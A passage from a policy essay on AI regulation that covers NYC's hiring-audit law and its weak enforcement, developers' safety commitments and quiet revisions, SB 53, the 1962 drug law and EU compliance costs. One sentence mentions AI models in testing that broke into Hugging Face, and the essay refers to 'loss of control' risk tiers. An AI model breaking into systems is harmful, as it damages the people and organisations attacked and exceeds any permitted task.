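| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
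| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards the professional jobs that Cornell graduates get, so compliance elsewhere may differ.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same hiring tool, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

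Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that shows a large gap between groups could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, even though the auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

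### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

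All 32 companies in the department's review had at least published something, so the review left out employers that ignored the law altogether. Those are the employers an inspector would most want to find.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations fully and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. This will make it hard to test its belief that violations are uncommon. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells the bias audits that the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

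### What a published audit can miss

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits that employers, software vendors and auditors had published by November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in this larger collection. That is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%.

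Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio is about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the rest, the figure was 28%.

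Some auditors had no real applicants to study, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which reveal nothing about how the tool treats people.

Totals can also hide discrimination in individual jobs. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 160 of 800 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
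| Sales | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) | 1.39 |

Women do worse than men in each job but better in the total, because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish the total from the ratio for each job. In a real case, at Barcelona's public employment agency, women were 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed the process step by step and found that women reached the shortlist for full-time jobs at about 0.76 times men's rate.

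### Did the law change anything for applicants?

The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had become reluctant to use them. Whether this helped applicants depends on who replaced the software. A human recruiter may be more biased than the software, and no law makes employers publish recruiters' selection rates.

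Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to see. The evidence supports only the criticism that a disclosure law achieves little if companies decide whether it applies to them and the authority rarely checks. It isn't evidence against audits that an authority assigns, collects and repeats.

Other states have chosen different rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. From October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about their AI tools but not to audit them. The Illinois rule addresses the harm more directly, but an applicant who suspects discrimination needs numbers to prove it, and New York's law was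 supposed to supply them.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the authority, which would publish them in one place. The city could go further and require each large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Filing neither would then be a violation, and inspectors could check a sample of the statements.

### Do developers keep their safety commitments?

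Frontier developers have made promises since 2023, and researchers have begun to score how well they keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions for each company. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights against theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But the scores are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company with excellent security may have scored low because it preferred not to describe it. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

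In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks from AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

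Companies also change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Companies' own announcements didn't clearly identify 64% of the changes that mattered, or 30% if mentioning the general topic counts. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to identify these clearly than changes that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. Weakening a promise may also be reasonable, for instance if it required a test that turned out to be useless.

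California requires AI developers to explain revisions to their frameworks, but not to list each change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its main framework. Requiring all developers to do this would cost almost nothing and make it much harder to drop a promise quietly.

The transparency laws have clearly changed what companies write, but it is less clear whether they have changed what companies do. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that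 it complies. It assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

This dispute shows a benefit of the law, because outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with a promise it must keep. It also shows the law's weakness, because the fines are small and OpenAI would have had fewer obligations if it had promised less.

A separate California law on training data has produced little information so far. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI responded with broad categories such as publicly available data and data from partners, and Google covered all its generative AI services in one brief statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers also report inconsistently on outside tests and that, by some analyses, the quality of these reports has declined.

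Large effects were perhaps never likely, since CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already did. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes SB 53 for obtaining "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. Court cases may provide stronger evidence of how companies behave. In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These are allegations, but the case may bring out internal records.

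### Lessons from the 1962 drug law

Economists have studied the supervision of medicines for half a century. The best-known critical study is Sam Peltzman's 1973 analysis of the 1962 American law that required companies to prove their drugs effective before selling them. The number of new drugs fell from about 43 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to the law.

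He then used sales data to estimate the law's benefit. If the law kept useless drugs off the market, doctors should have abandoned more of the drugs introduced before 1962 than of those introduced later, as they discovered which ones didn't work. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

Thomas McGuire and two colleagues objected in 1975 to judging a drug's value by its sales. Doctors often can't tell whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway. Later evidence supports that objection. The government reviewed drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades.

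Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested the claim about innovation by comparing the United States with Britain, which didn't adopt the American requirement in the 1960s. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. The American law probably did real damage to innovation, though much less than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

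From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees so that it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost, even if faster reviews were to blame for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed this finding. Together, the two studies suggest that hiring more reviewers helps but rushing them is risky.

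For AI, Peltzman's study is a better warning against requirements that go beyond safety, such as making a developer prove that a chatbot is useful, than against safety checks before release. Peltzman didn't study whether governments should require those checks, which American law had required for drugs since 1938. Under that law, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide.

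Sales would also be an even worse guide to AI than to drugs, because the victim of a hacking tool never bought it, whereas a patient at least takes the medicine. Drug trials take years, while the reviews of frontier models in 2026 took weeks. The lesson that carries over best is to measure both the harm a review prevents and the benefit it delays, because officials get blamed for approving a bad product, but nobody can name the people a late product would have helped.

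### What does compliance cost?

Most figures for the EU's AI Act are forecasts from 2021, before lawmakers settled the text.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The think tank CEPS and two consultancies, for the European Commission | One high-risk system that costs €170,000 to build | €6,000–7,000 to comply, plus €3,000–7,500 for checks |
| The same study | A quality management system for a company that has none | €193,000–330,000 to set up, about €71,000 a year to maintain |
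| The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank with funding from technology companies | The whole European economy over five years | €31 billion |
| The same think tank | A firm with €10 million turnover that uses one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |

The Commission wanted the law and the Center opposed it, so neither set of figures comes from a disinterested sponsor. The CEPS researchers replied that the Center had misused their numbers, in particular by assuming that firms did not already have a quality management system. That assumption matters a lot because a maker of medical software has had such a system for years, while a start-up that sells hiring software may have to build one from nothing.

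The start-up also has less revenue to pay for it. If its turnover is €10 million, a €260,000 system costs 2.6% of a year's revenue. The simpler paperwork under the 2026 amendments may reduce that cost, but nobody will know the actual figure until the duties begin.

The EU's general privacy law has applied since 2018, so researchers can measure its effects instead of forecasting them. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared after the law took effect, while the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have survived only by misusing personal data, and the law was partly meant to remove such apps. But the study is a good reason to expect that supervision will prevent some small AI products from ever appearing, a loss that won't show up in complaints.

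Suspending a product that people already rely on does more immediate harm. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the website GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, partly because people learned to get round the block. As a result of the suspension, Italians got clearer privacy information, a way to keep their conversations out of training, and an age check for new users. Whether these protections justified the brief loss of output depends on how much one values privacy.

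### Three views of what to do

Supporters of strong control before release would accept delayed products and some wrong refusals to prevent irreversible harm. The break-ins of 2026 strengthen their case, but its weak point is execution. New York's experience suggests that an authority with too few experts may approve documents without reducing the danger, and government approval could even make people less careful.

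Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. This gives institutions time to adapt. They also argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because its safety depends on the setting in which it is used. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the message went to a million strangers from a new address.

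Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, and leave medicine, cars and banking to the regulators who know those fields. They support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are useful however AI develops. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone, and defenders would have less experience with the attacks they face.

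Much of this has held up well for hacking, where quick software repairs protect people whichever model an attacker uses. But slow adoption gives less protection than the essay suggests, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Some dangers also lack a good second line of defence. For example, a country can't vaccinate its population against a new pathogen as quickly as a bank can install a software update.

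Resilience also requires supervision, because somebody has to make banks install updates and hospitals keep backups. The costs fall on businesses that didn't create the danger. The disagreement with the first group is mostly about where to use limited money and expertise, and many governments could reasonably do some of both.

**Limits on the state.** Others fear the government that supervises AI more than the AI itself, because a company can do a great deal of damage but can't imprison its critics as a government can. A government that decides who may use the most capable models could keep them for its own police and army, deny them to opponents, or make approval depend on what a chatbot says about the president. China already uses content tests for political control, and American officials have applied pressure without publishing their criteria.

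Without public supervision, a few unelected executives would hold much of this power, but that doesn't justify giving officials wide discretion. The legal limits on licensing described earlier would partly address the worry about officials' power. An expiry date on the law would also help, because legislators would have to vote again after, say, five years, with evidence about what the law had achieved.

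### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence, while others would survive even if everybody agreed on the numbers.

| Question | Mainly about | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Does early access to a hacking model help defenders more than attackers? | Facts | Records of repairs and break-ins after each release |
| How often do examiners miss a dangerous model? | Facts | Secret trials with models whose abilities researchers already know |
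| How likely is a catastrophe in the next ten years? | Facts, but very uncertain ones | Near-miss reports, forecasts with a public record |
| How much benefit should people give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe? | Values | Public debate and elections |
| Should a fairer ranking count for more than a cheaper one? | Values | Legislation |
| Are officials or companies more likely to abuse their power? | Both | Each side's record, and rules that limit the damage |

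Suppose a strict rule would delay a medical product and certainly cause 1,000 deaths. Without the rule, there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 either way, but people disagree about which option is worse, and no test of a model could settle the disagreement. Some consider only the expected deaths and are indifferent. Others think a disaster on that scale is worse than the sum of its deaths because a society may not recover from it. Others refuse to sacrifice 1,000 people to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

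Governments could produce much better evidence on the factual questions than they have. When the EU's duties for hiring software begin, authorities won't be able to inspect every developer in the first year. They could choose by lottery whom to inspect first, and a year later use the same test to measure discrimination in the products of developers they have inspected and those they haven't. If New York City had done this in 2023, it might know by now whether its inspections make hiring fairer.
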